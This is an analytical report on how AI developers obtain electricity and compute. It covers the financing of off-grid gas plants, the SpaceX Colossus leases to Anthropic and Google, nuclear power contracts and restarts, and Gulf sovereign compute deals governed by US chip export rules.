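According to Thomas, AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had leased more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power by mid-2026. That is about five times the private capacity then running in the country, although much of the leased capacity had not yet been built. A frontier developer can use a power plant without owning it, but it needs a supplier willing to build for it, and that depends on who will finance the plant.

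### Three ways to pay for the plant

Developing a data center site on the grid used to be cheap. A small company could request a connection, post a modest letter of credit, spend a few million dollars in all and sell the site to a hyperscaler. An off-grid site is worth little until somebody commits to a power plant. Holbrook and colleagues describe three arrangements that have worked:

- **Full ownership.** The AI developer builds the plant for its own use. xAI did this. It had no landlord or power supplier to wait for, but it had to find the money and bear the whole loss if something went wrong.
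- **Power included in the lease.** A data center developer takes responsibility for the plant along with the building and recovers the cost through the rent. The two together often cost more than $20 million per megawatt. That fits Epoch AI's estimates, on which everything except the computers costs about $14 million per megawatt at a grid-powered site.
- **Separate contracts.** A data center developer and a power company market a site together, but the customer signs one contract for the building and another for the electricity. Some of Oracle's sites for OpenAI work this way.

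Under separate contracts, the customer carries the risk that the building and the engines are not ready at the same time. It may owe rent on a building it cannot use because the engines are late, or owe a power company for electricity before the building is ready. When the lease includes power, one company is responsible for both, which is probably worth a higher rent to a tenant with billions of dollars of chips on order.

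Energy-as-a-service suppliers have emerged around the second and third arrangements. They sell electricity under long contracts that guarantee a set capacity and uptime. VoltaGrid, Williams and Solaris work this way, as do some manufacturers, including Bloom Energy and Enchanted Rock. A supplier can bring leased generators and truck in compressed gas while it builds the permanent plant and waits for a pipeline. The AI company pays for power as it uses it, so the supplier and its lenders cover the up-front cost.

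Lenders want a tenant first because an off-grid plant has nobody else to sell power to. If the tenant goes bankrupt, the engines could be resold, but the foundations, pipes and wiring could not. So lenders ask for a long-term contract with a customer that can pay, and the contract has to specify what happens when the plant fails. Tenants, however, wait for a credible schedule before they commit. A developer can resolve this deadlock with its own capital or with a customer whose credit satisfies everyone else.

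Holbrook and colleagues argue that this no longer puts private power at a disadvantage to the grid. The grid has little spare capacity left, so a new gigawatt connection also requires somebody to pay for new generation, often several billion dollars. Utilities also tend to accept weaker penalties for late delivery than private suppliers do. The argument is persuasive for a tenant with good credit but much less so for one without it.

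The financial standard for building private power can be high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, yet its Texas campus still had a guarantee from Google, a much richer company and one of its rivals. A new lab with a good model but no such partner would have a harder time. On this evidence, the financing of private power favors a few companies because they have strong balance sheets or partners that do, and owning energy has little to do with it.

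### A power project without a tenant

Fermi America planned Project Matador, in Texas, as an enormous private grid for AI data centers, but had yet to find a tenant, and the lack of one had cut off the money for construction. This is the stalled Texas project that Cleanview identified from satellite images.

Some developers order generators before announcing a tenant. Homer City, a 4.5 GW project in Pennsylvania, was expecting its first turbines in June 2026 although it had not announced a main tenant. Joule, a developer in Utah, had 455 MW of equipment due by late 2026 and no tenant either. These developers found enough capital to order early, risking being left with generators and no customer. Vantage did the same on a smaller scale in Virginia, where the local utility had told it that a connection was many years away. It trucked in eight turbines, and its data center has run entirely on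 them since September 2025.

Cleanview chose Matador as a contrast to the projects that were going ahead, so it is weak evidence of how often off-grid projects fail. It is better evidence that controlling land and fuel does not let a company decide who can develop frontier AI, since AI companies leased elsewhere instead of competing to sign with Fermi.

### xAI rents to its competitors

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and took over the Colossus campuses. In May, Anthropic, which had no power plant of its own, announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the first frontier campus to supply its own power at scale. That capacity was more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits the same day, doubling the five-hour limit for its coding product on most paid plans.

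SpaceX's share prospectus showed that the deal was larger than announced. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) described this as SpaceX's second such agreement with an AI competitor within weeks. Together, the two contracts came to about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

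Anthropic has since expanded its lease. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX disclosed in June with those in Anthropic's share registration in October. The Google terms come from Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
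| End of term | May 2029 | During 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total over the full term | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
| Either side may first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 | After December 31, 2026 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The October fee comes to about $37 billion a year. The $120.5 billion total is a maximum that the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026).

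SpaceX is already collecting much of this money. Its AI segment, which includes the leases, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). One customer, which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of the whole company's revenue that quarter.

### Why the owner rented

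The fourth link in the claim is that the few companies with their own power keep the capacity from their rivals. xAI instead made capacity available to rivals. How much this weakens the link depends on why it did so, and there are several possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the company had computers to spare, and Fortune describes the capacity it rented out as unused. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, which reported that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers because the connections were too slow and the chips did not match. If so, the site was worth less to xAI than to a tenant that could use it on its own. An owner's decision to rent out capacity it cannot use well is weak evidence of what it would do with capacity it wants.

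These problems explain only part of the deal. About a third of the chips in the June terms were at Colossus 2, where xAI was training Grok 5, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's monthly fee rose about two and a half times by October, and Google's contract came weeks after Anthropic's. SpaceX seems to have decided that renting to competitors was a good business, not only a way to use one awkward building.

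The model of developers A and B gives a reason for xAI to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic. In that example, an owner with spare power does better by renting it out unless the two companies' products are close substitutes or the owner's own customers would pay more for the capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 held more than half of the compute installed at xAI's two main campuses. However, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits, and compute was worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, so both could gain from a lease.

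SpaceX also needed the money. It sold shares to the public in June, and in the third quarter it spent $19.6 billion on capital projects against revenue of $14.6 billion, so it had a strong reason to rent out every chip it could. Google and Microsoft have much larger profits from other businesses and could afford to leave capacity idle, or use it at a loss, if they thought shutting out a rival was worth it. Both still rent computers to Anthropic and OpenAI.

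### What the tenants pay

The leases keep Anthropic at the frontier, but at a high price. Colossus 1 had about 1.4 kilowatts of capacity per chip. If Colossus 2 had the same, the June contract covered about 440 MW and cost $34 billion a year per gigawatt. Newer chips usually draw more power, but even if those at Colossus 2 needed twice as much, the contract covered about 590 MW and cost around $26 billion a year per gigawatt. Google pays about $37 billion a year per gigawatt, also assuming doubled power. Microsoft's contract with Nebius in New Jersey comes to $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt.

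These figures are rough, and part of the difference is unrelated to scarce power. SpaceX's computers were already running, while Nebius had yet to deliver most of its capacity and was struggling to get a permit for its on-site gas plant. Microsoft also signed for five years, and a tenant that can leave at 90 days' notice would expect to pay more. GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent in 2026 by the time Anthropic signed. Still, a price more than twice as high supports Epoch AI's suggestion that Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

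The rent of $26 billion per gigawatt is higher than the roughly $21 billion per gigawatt that AI After Hours estimates Anthropic earned across its whole business. The lease makes sense only if the extra chips earn much more than Anthropic's average, for example by serving customers that it would otherwise turn away. At the same rent, OpenAI, which earned $12.6 billion per gigawatt by the newsletter's figure, would need an even larger improvement. These prices therefore keep out developers with few paying customers, even though the owner has not refused anybody.

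This is close to the case in which a power company rents to anyone, because both developers keep running and much of the profit from scarcity goes to the owner. The profit then pays for the owner's next campuses. Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 GW of compute online by the end of 2027 and has said that Anthropic could seek another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Musk has an interest in making demand look strong, and 13 GW would be more than seven times what SpaceX had deployed at the end of September. If even a third of that capacity comes online, a developer that probably ranked fifth in compute two years earlier will be one of the larger companies renting out compute.

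### The owner's power to end the lease

Anthropic's leases run into 2029, but it is assured of the compute only until the spring of 2027. If SpaceX gives notice on the first day it can, one agreement ends in early April and the other at the end of May. Google's contract could end at about the same time. Replacing the capacity would take much longer than the 90 days' notice, since gas engines alone have lead times of 15 to 24 months. A developer that lost several hundred megawatts that quickly would have to cut its customers' usage or its research while it looked for replacement capacity.

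SpaceX wanted this freedom. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", according to Cape Fear Advisors. In June, SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. This claim supported their argument that SpaceX did not depend on the contracts and need not publish them in full. But the claim is plausible while compute is scarce, and it means ending the lease would cost SpaceX less than the size of the contract suggests.

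The same clause protects Anthropic from being tied to an expensive supplier. Reports in November said it might stop renting after mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite was more likely, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Anthropic has other suppliers, including Amazon and Google, and plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The SpaceX ceiling of $120.5 billion is about a fifth of that $567 billion. Losing the Colossus chips at short notice would hurt Anthropic badly but would probably not push it out of frontier development.

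A smaller developer that rented most of its compute from one competitor would be in a much weaker position. The owner could take the capacity back just as the tenant's model became a threat, and fear of this might keep the tenant from building its business there. Under Hart's theory, such a company will want to own what it depends on, and Anthropic's plans for its own data centers are consistent with that. Owners can therefore have an advantage even when they are willing to rent, because they control whether the supply continues.

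### How far the cases reach

Some owners rent capacity to rivals, but how often they refuse is unknown because no public record lists the developers they turned down. Both of SpaceX's tenants were already among the largest users of AI compute, and none of the campuses in the table brought a new company to the frontier. Google rented from SpaceX even though it had more AI chips than any other company, which suggests that ready-to-use capacity was scarce even for the richest companies.

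The sample is also small and skewed toward well-known projects. SpaceX is the only frontier developer that had both built its own power at scale and leased much of the resulting compute to rivals. It did so in the year it sold shares to the public, with capacity it had trouble using. In September 2026, OpenAI's largest off-grid campus was only about to start operating. OpenAI may need every chip there, which would leave it with nothing to rent out and no need for a policy of excluding rivals.

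Much of the ownership information comes from a few research firms that sell data on these projects, and from companies with reasons to present them well. The contracts are better documented, since SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed the main terms to the SEC and their accounts are consistent. But the leases are only months old, and SpaceX agreed to them when it had spare capacity. Neither side could yet give notice under the October terms.

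## Nuclear contracts and when they deliver

The largest technology companies have signed deals with US nuclear operators and reactor designers for about 16 GW of electricity, roughly three times what all private gas plants at US data centers could produce in October 2026. Most of it would come from plants that already run or from reactors that have not been built. Most of the deals are power purchase agreements, in which the buyer commits to buying a plant's output for 15 to 25 years and the owner uses that commitment to raise money.

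In nearly all of these deals, the plant feeds the public grid and the buyer's data centers draw from the grid elsewhere. The contract therefore does not give a data center a grid connection, and it usually does not shorten the wait for one.

### Buying from a plant that already runs

Suppose a region's power plants can supply 100 GW at the yearly peak, when customers need 95 GW. A company opens a 1 GW data center there and contracts to buy the whole output of a 1 GW reactor that has run since the 1980s. The reactor was already part of the region's supply, so supply stays at 100 GW while demand rises to 96 GW. The spare margin falls from 5 GW to 4 GW, as it would have without the contract. If the company had instead paid to reopen a closed 1 GW reactor, the margin would have stayed at 5 GW.

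Meta's deal for the Clinton plant in Illinois is almost entirely for existing capacity. Constellation, the plant's owner and the largest US nuclear operator, agreed to supply 1,121 MW for 20 years from June 2027, of which only 30 MW is new (Constellation, 2025). The plant will keep feeding the local grid, and Meta will get its "clean energy attributes", which let a company count carbon-free generation against its own electricity use.

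Constellation argues that the deal still protects supply. It had planned to close Clinton in 2017 after years of losses, but a state subsidy that ends in mid-2027 kept the plant open. If Clinton would otherwise have shut, Meta's payments keep 1.1 GW on the grid. That was a good argument in 2017 but is much weaker now, because owners who are spending heavily to revive closed reactors are unlikely to shut a working one.

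Amazon's deal with Talen Energy is the main nuclear contract that began with a direct connection to the plant. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside Talen's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, intending to take power straight from the reactors. FERC rejected a request to raise that direct supply from 300 to 480 MW. In June 2025 the companies announced a larger deal, for up to 1,920 MW through 2042, which would move to delivery over the grid and which Talen expected to bring in $18 billion in revenue. A direct connection can save a data center years of waiting, but it takes the reactor's output away from other customers just as grid delivery does.

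Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, makes a different case for using existing plants, arguing that the country cannot wait for a new power plant before connecting each data center (*Second-quarter updates from Constellation*, Nuclear News, 2026). He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds wherever a region has spare generating capacity. It also implies that these contracts use up that capacity. Martucci (2026) reports in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* that the company has since begun to offer contracts that pair its existing plants with batteries, new generation or customers who agree to cut their power use.

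### Restarts and upgrades

Restarting a closed reactor adds supply because it was producing no power. In September 2024, Constellation announced that Microsoft would buy power for 20 years from Three Mile Island Unit 1, an 835 MW reactor that closed in 2019. (The 1979 accident was at Unit 2.) Microsoft will use the purchase to match the power its data centers use across the PJM region.

Constellation first expected to restart the plant, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, in 2028, but now expects to do so in the second half of 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has finished its environmental review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The federal government has lent $1 billion for the project.

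A plant that once fed the grid needs permission to do so again. In June 2026, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from a plant it owns in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). An owner without a second plant could not have done this.

Two other restarts are under way, at Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. The three restarts would together restore 2.25 GW, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Google has contracted for power from Duane Arnold, which its owner, NextEra, planned to reopen in early 2029. The Associated Press knows of no commercial reactor that has generated electricity again after starting decommissioning, so the planned dates are uncertain. Palisades is the furthest along,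 but its owner paused fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thinks the owners are not spending enough on safety.

Owners can also raise a running reactor's output by replacing turbines, steam generators and control systems, a change called an uprate. Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation pays for 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 billion per gigawatt, and expects the first uprate by 2028. A second, 15-year agreement gives Google 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants in PJM, so about a quarter of the combined 3,590 MW is new.

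Amazon has a similar contract for a 190 MW expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland (Walton 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Google is also supporting about 96 MW of uprates at two plants in Georgia.

### Reactors nobody has finished

Small modular reactors are designed to produce up to about 300 MW each, and companies hope to make their parts in factories. The NRC approved the first US construction permit for one, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in September 2026, according to *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026).

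Google's October 2024 agreement with Kairos Power, a California reactor designer, calls for up to 500 MW by 2035. The first plant, Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, will supply up to 50 MW, less than a twentieth of what the largest AI campus uses. Nuclear News' *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge* (2026) reported that Kairos received its permits in November 2024, broke ground in April 2026 and expects to start operating the plant by 2030. An earlier reactor under construction on the same campus will not generate electricity.

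Google's commitment to Hermes 2 is smaller than headlines suggested. Under the 2024 terms, Google was to buy Hermes 2's electricity. Kairos Power has since signed a binding contract to sell the power to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, and Google receives the clean energy attributes. POWER Magazine reported that neither TVA nor Kairos would disclose the contract's length or how they share the risks.

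Amazon's first project with the reactor designer X-energy is further off. Energy Northwest, a public power agency, plans to build up to twelve X-energy reactors near Richland, Washington, in its Cascade project. Amazon has the right to buy power from the first 320 MW, with an option to expand to 960 MW, but the NRC had no permit application as of November 30, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). Hermes 2 will need at least five years to go from permit to producing power. At that pace, Cascade would start in 2033 or later even if it had a permit in 2028.

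In January 2026, Meta announced the largest set of new reactors. Oklo, a reactor startup, is to build 1.2 GW in Ohio. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, is to build two reactors totaling 690 MW, and Meta has rights to the output of up to six more. Neither Oklo nor TerraPower has put a commercial reactor into operation. On the same day, Meta agreed to buy 2,176 MW from two running Ohio plants owned by Vistra, plus 433 MW from uprates, which increase the output of existing reactors.

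### The deals by delivery date

The table lists the main deals with a target date. For the Vistra, Duane Arnold, Oklo and TerraPower projects, it uses the dates the companies gave when they announced the projects.

| Expected power | Buyer and plant | Capacity | State of the plant | Route | Buyer's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising to full volume by 2032 | Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 MW | Running | Direct at first, then grid | Through 2042 |
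| Late 2026, uprates to 2034 | Meta, Vistra plants | 2,609 MW, 433 MW of it new | Running | Grid | 20 years |
| June 2027 | Meta, Clinton | 1,121 MW, 30 MW of it new | Running | Grid | 20 years |
| Second half of 2027 | Microsoft, Crane | 835 MW | Closed in 2019 | Grid | 20 years |
| From 2028 | Google, Constellation uprates | 890 MW | Running | Grid | 20 years |
| Early 2029 | Google, Duane Arnold | About 615 MW | Closed in 2020 | Grid | 25 years |
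| 2030 | Google, Hermes 2 | 50 MW | Under construction | Grid | Clean energy attributes only |
| From 2030 | Meta, Oklo | 1,200 MW | Not built | Grid | Prepayment toward early work |
| From 2032 | Meta, TerraPower | 690 MW | Not built | Not settled at signing | Funding for early development |
| 2033 or later (estimate) | Amazon, Cascade | 320 MW, up to 960 MW | No permit application | Grid | Right to buy |

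Including Google's 2.7 GW and the smaller uprates, running plants supply about 7.9 GW of the total, and unfinished reactors would supply up to 5.4 GW. Restarts and uprates account for the remaining 3.1 GW, some of which will not arrive until the 2030s. Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to add more than 50 GW of data centers in 2027 alone. Nuclear power is therefore a minor source of new electricity for AI this decade, and gas is filling most of the gap.

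### What the contracts show about concentration

The buyers are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Oracle plans to take part of the output of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin. Lenders will trust these companies' promises to pay into the 2040s. A new AI lab would need a guarantor, and even Anthropic needed Google's backing for its gas-powered campus in Texas.

Good credit matters more than being an AI company for getting a nuclear contract. Walmart signed for 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant in June 2026, mainly to run a distribution center. Constellation also sells to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, so it behaves like the power company in the theoretical example that rents to anyone. Its reactors produced 44,160 gigawatt-hours in the second quarter of 2026, an average of about 20 GW. Its contracts for existing output with Meta and Google, plus those it signed in the second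 quarter, cover at most a quarter of that. Later buyers can probably still get a share, though at a higher price.

Nuclear power doesn't explain who leads now, because little of the power in the table, apart from Susquehanna's, was due before 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached the frontier without buying any of it. They rent from companies that did, or run on gas. Long contracts could help Google and Meta later by fixing the price of their electricity, but electricity is a small part of what a frontier data center costs.

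Paying for new generation might also become a condition for connecting to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues already find that a new gigawatt connection requires somebody to pay for new generation. If utilities made that a general rule, a company that had financed 890 MW of uprates could get its next campus connected while a rival with the same chips was still looking for a plant to fund. Such a rule is more likely to cause concentration than the electricity itself, but this depends on regulators counting a contract in one place toward a connection in another.

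### Who gets the first reactors

Early buyers may also be securing a place in the queue for reactors in the 2030s. Google's agreement with Kairos is an order for a series of plants of one design. Amazon and X-energy announced a goal of more than 5 GW by 2039, which would take over 60 of X-energy's 80 MW reactors. If factories can make only a few reactors a year, developers that order later could wait as long as buyers of large gas turbines do today. A right to buy, such as Amazon's at Cascade, reserves a place in the queue without obliging the company to pay for the power.

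So far, though, some of the earliest places in the queue belong to companies outside AI. Patel (2026) reported in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* that the first X-energy plant to receive an NRC construction permit, granted on November 9, is for the chemical maker Dow. Going first is also expensive. Kairos says its arrangement with Google limits development costs to the first movers and should make later units cheaper, which would help rivals that waited.

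The early reactor orders could shut out other buyers, depending on contract terms the companies have mostly kept private. The most important term is whether a reactor designer may sell to a buyer's competitors before filling that buyer's order. The early orders would also matter only if grid power stayed short into the mid-2030s and companies that ordered later could not get gas plants either.

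## Sovereign compute deals: building where a state supplies the power

Most of the reactors that technology companies have ordered will not run until the 2030s. A developer that needs power sooner can build in a country whose government has electricity to offer. The host often adds land, money and quick approval. The largest of these sovereign compute deals are in the Persian Gulf. Before the war with Iran began in February 2026, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) planned a combined 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Little of it was running by November.

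### What the host offers and what it wants

Electricity prices are a good reason to build in the Gulf rather than in Europe, but no reason to leave the United States. Before the war, industrial power in the Gulf cost about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. At that price, powering a gigawatt of servers would cost about $190 million a year more than at Epoch AI's assumed US price, or roughly 2 percent of the campus's annual cost to its owner.

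A host state can offer power quickly only if it has some to spare. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the UAE's planned campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The state would therefore have to add supply for it. Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, had to negotiate for power even though it is state-owned. In 2025 it had secured power for a 100 MW data center and was in talks with the energy minister and power companies about the rest, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*.

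Construction in the Gulf has been no faster than at the quickest American sites. Builders began clearing land for the first phase of the UAE campus in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects its first 200 MW for December 2026, about 18 months later. xAI had its first Memphis chips running about four months after work began. Building in the Gulf is still faster than building at an American site that has to wait five years for a grid connection, but a developer with its own gas engines can build as quickly in the United States.

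Money may attract developers more than power does. In many of these deals, the Gulf state provides the project capital, which reduces the American partner's risk, according to Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Middle East Institute, 2026). Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) suggests that companies plan data centers in the Gulf partly to build ties with its investors. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion.

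In return, the hosts want computing and business at home. xAI's agreement with Humain includes deploying its Grok models across Saudi Arabia (Middle East AI News, *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*). Humain is also planning a venture fund of $10 billion or more that will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centers for some of their computing or to hiring in the kingdom (Hancock 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*).

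### The UAE campus

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5 GW data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is building the campus, and American companies are to run the data centers. The compute is reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

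The first phase of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners alongside G42. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI put the site's running capacity at zero and projected the full gigawatt for around January 2028. Both estimates are rough because its latest satellite image was a year old. That image showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of others. The remaining 4 GW of the campus is only planned.

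Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the Stargate chips. Under a preliminary 2025 agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027 (Freifeld, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*). G42 would get a fifth of them and US companies the rest. Over the life of the deal, G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s (Fortune, *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, 2025). G42's share may still do little for Emirati developers, since OpenAI is expected to use the first gigawatt.

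In return for this access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also promised to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) described a dollar-for-dollar match, with some of the American half going to Stargate's US sites. These promises are part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment pledge, about two and a half times the country's annual output based on figures in Fortune (2025).

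If the UAE keeps its commitment, the United States will get at least one gigawatt of capacity for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI will benefit from the capacity in both countries.

Microsoft has a smaller but more advanced operation in the country. By November 2025 it had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips there, which need at most about 30 MW. It imported them under Biden administration licenses as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment.

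### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025. The company aims to build 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. In early 2026, the kingdom's data centers of all kinds had a combined capacity of 467 MW.

Humain also wants to supply 6 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2034 (Fortune, 2025). This is inconsistent with its goal of 6 GW by the same year, which would be 6 percent of the world's total only if that total were about 100 GW. SemiAnalysis expects developers to add more than 50 GW of data centers in 2027 alone.

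Two of Humain's partnerships are with companies that already develop or host frontier models. In November 2025, Humain, Nvidia and Amazon announced plans to put 150,000 chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh. That month, Humain and xAI also agreed to develop a 500 MW data center, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). It would be xAI's first large site outside the United States.

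Humain's own construction is smaller. Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that the company had broken ground on sites of up to 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam and planned to open them in the second quarter of 2026.

Saudi funding has become tighter. The Public Investment Fund has told the companies it owns to draw less on state funds, and Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public by 2029. Humain is also seeking investors for a $2.5 billion fund for new data centers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the Stargate UAE gigawatt, that would pay for less than 70 MW, although Humain could borrow against it to build more. Hancock cites the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal's estimate that the kingdom's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, even if it delivers only about half of its announced data centers.

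### Outside the Gulf

OpenAI also planned a Stargate site in Britain, but it paused the project because industrial electricity there costs more than four times as much as in the United States, according to The Next Web. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a fourfold price would add about $1.8 billion a year to the cost of running a gigawatt site, or a fifth of the total. A developer can absorb the gap between Gulf and American prices, but British prices would cancel much of the profit from a site it rents out. Britain has capital and a friendly relationship with Washington, so expensive power seems to have been the obstacle.

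Developers also use foreign sites without a sovereign deal. Two of the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, where a commercial company, DayOne, operates them.

The table separates what each project has announced from what is being built or running. A dash means the figure is uncertain or unpublished.

| Project | Announced | Under construction | Running | Chip owner | User |
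|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 200 MW | None in mid-November 2026 | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
| Rest of the UAE campus | 4 GW | – | None | – | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion plan | – | Over 21,000 chips | Microsoft | Microsoft's customers |
| Humain's own sites | 1.9 GW by 2030 | Up to 200 MW, due by mid-2026 | – | Humain | – |
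| Humain, Amazon and Nvidia | 150,000 chips | – | – | – | – |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | – | – | – | xAI |
| Stargate UK | Paused | – | – | – | OpenAI |

### How chip licenses give Washington a say

A host government controls the land and the power, but the chips come from American companies, so US export law applies to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which buyers need a license. Its regulations require one for the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but the bureau currently enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A site in Britain therefore needs no license today, although the bureau could start enforcing the requirement there. A site in the Gulf has needed US approval from the start.

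In 2025 the first large licenses for the UAE went to American companies with data centers there, not to G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. That November, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Epoch AI rates the computing power of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE as equal to 253,000 H100s. That is roughly 100,000 GB300s, so G42's approval covered about a third of the first phase. Humain's approval covered less than 6 percent of the 600,000 chips that CSIS says Nvidia could supply.

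Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not spell them out. The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the requirements a vague mandate and urged Washington to publish them.

G42's concessions give some idea of what Washington wants. It removed equipment from China's Huawei to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to US specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web. In April, the State Department tied the UAE's continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported.

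The clearest conditions are in a rule that took effect in July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lets these buyers receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

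Anyone else in the UAE needs a license or has to apply to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Anthropic is not on the list, and neither is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that helped found Stargate. However, Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that the bureau will look favorably on license applications that involve MGX.

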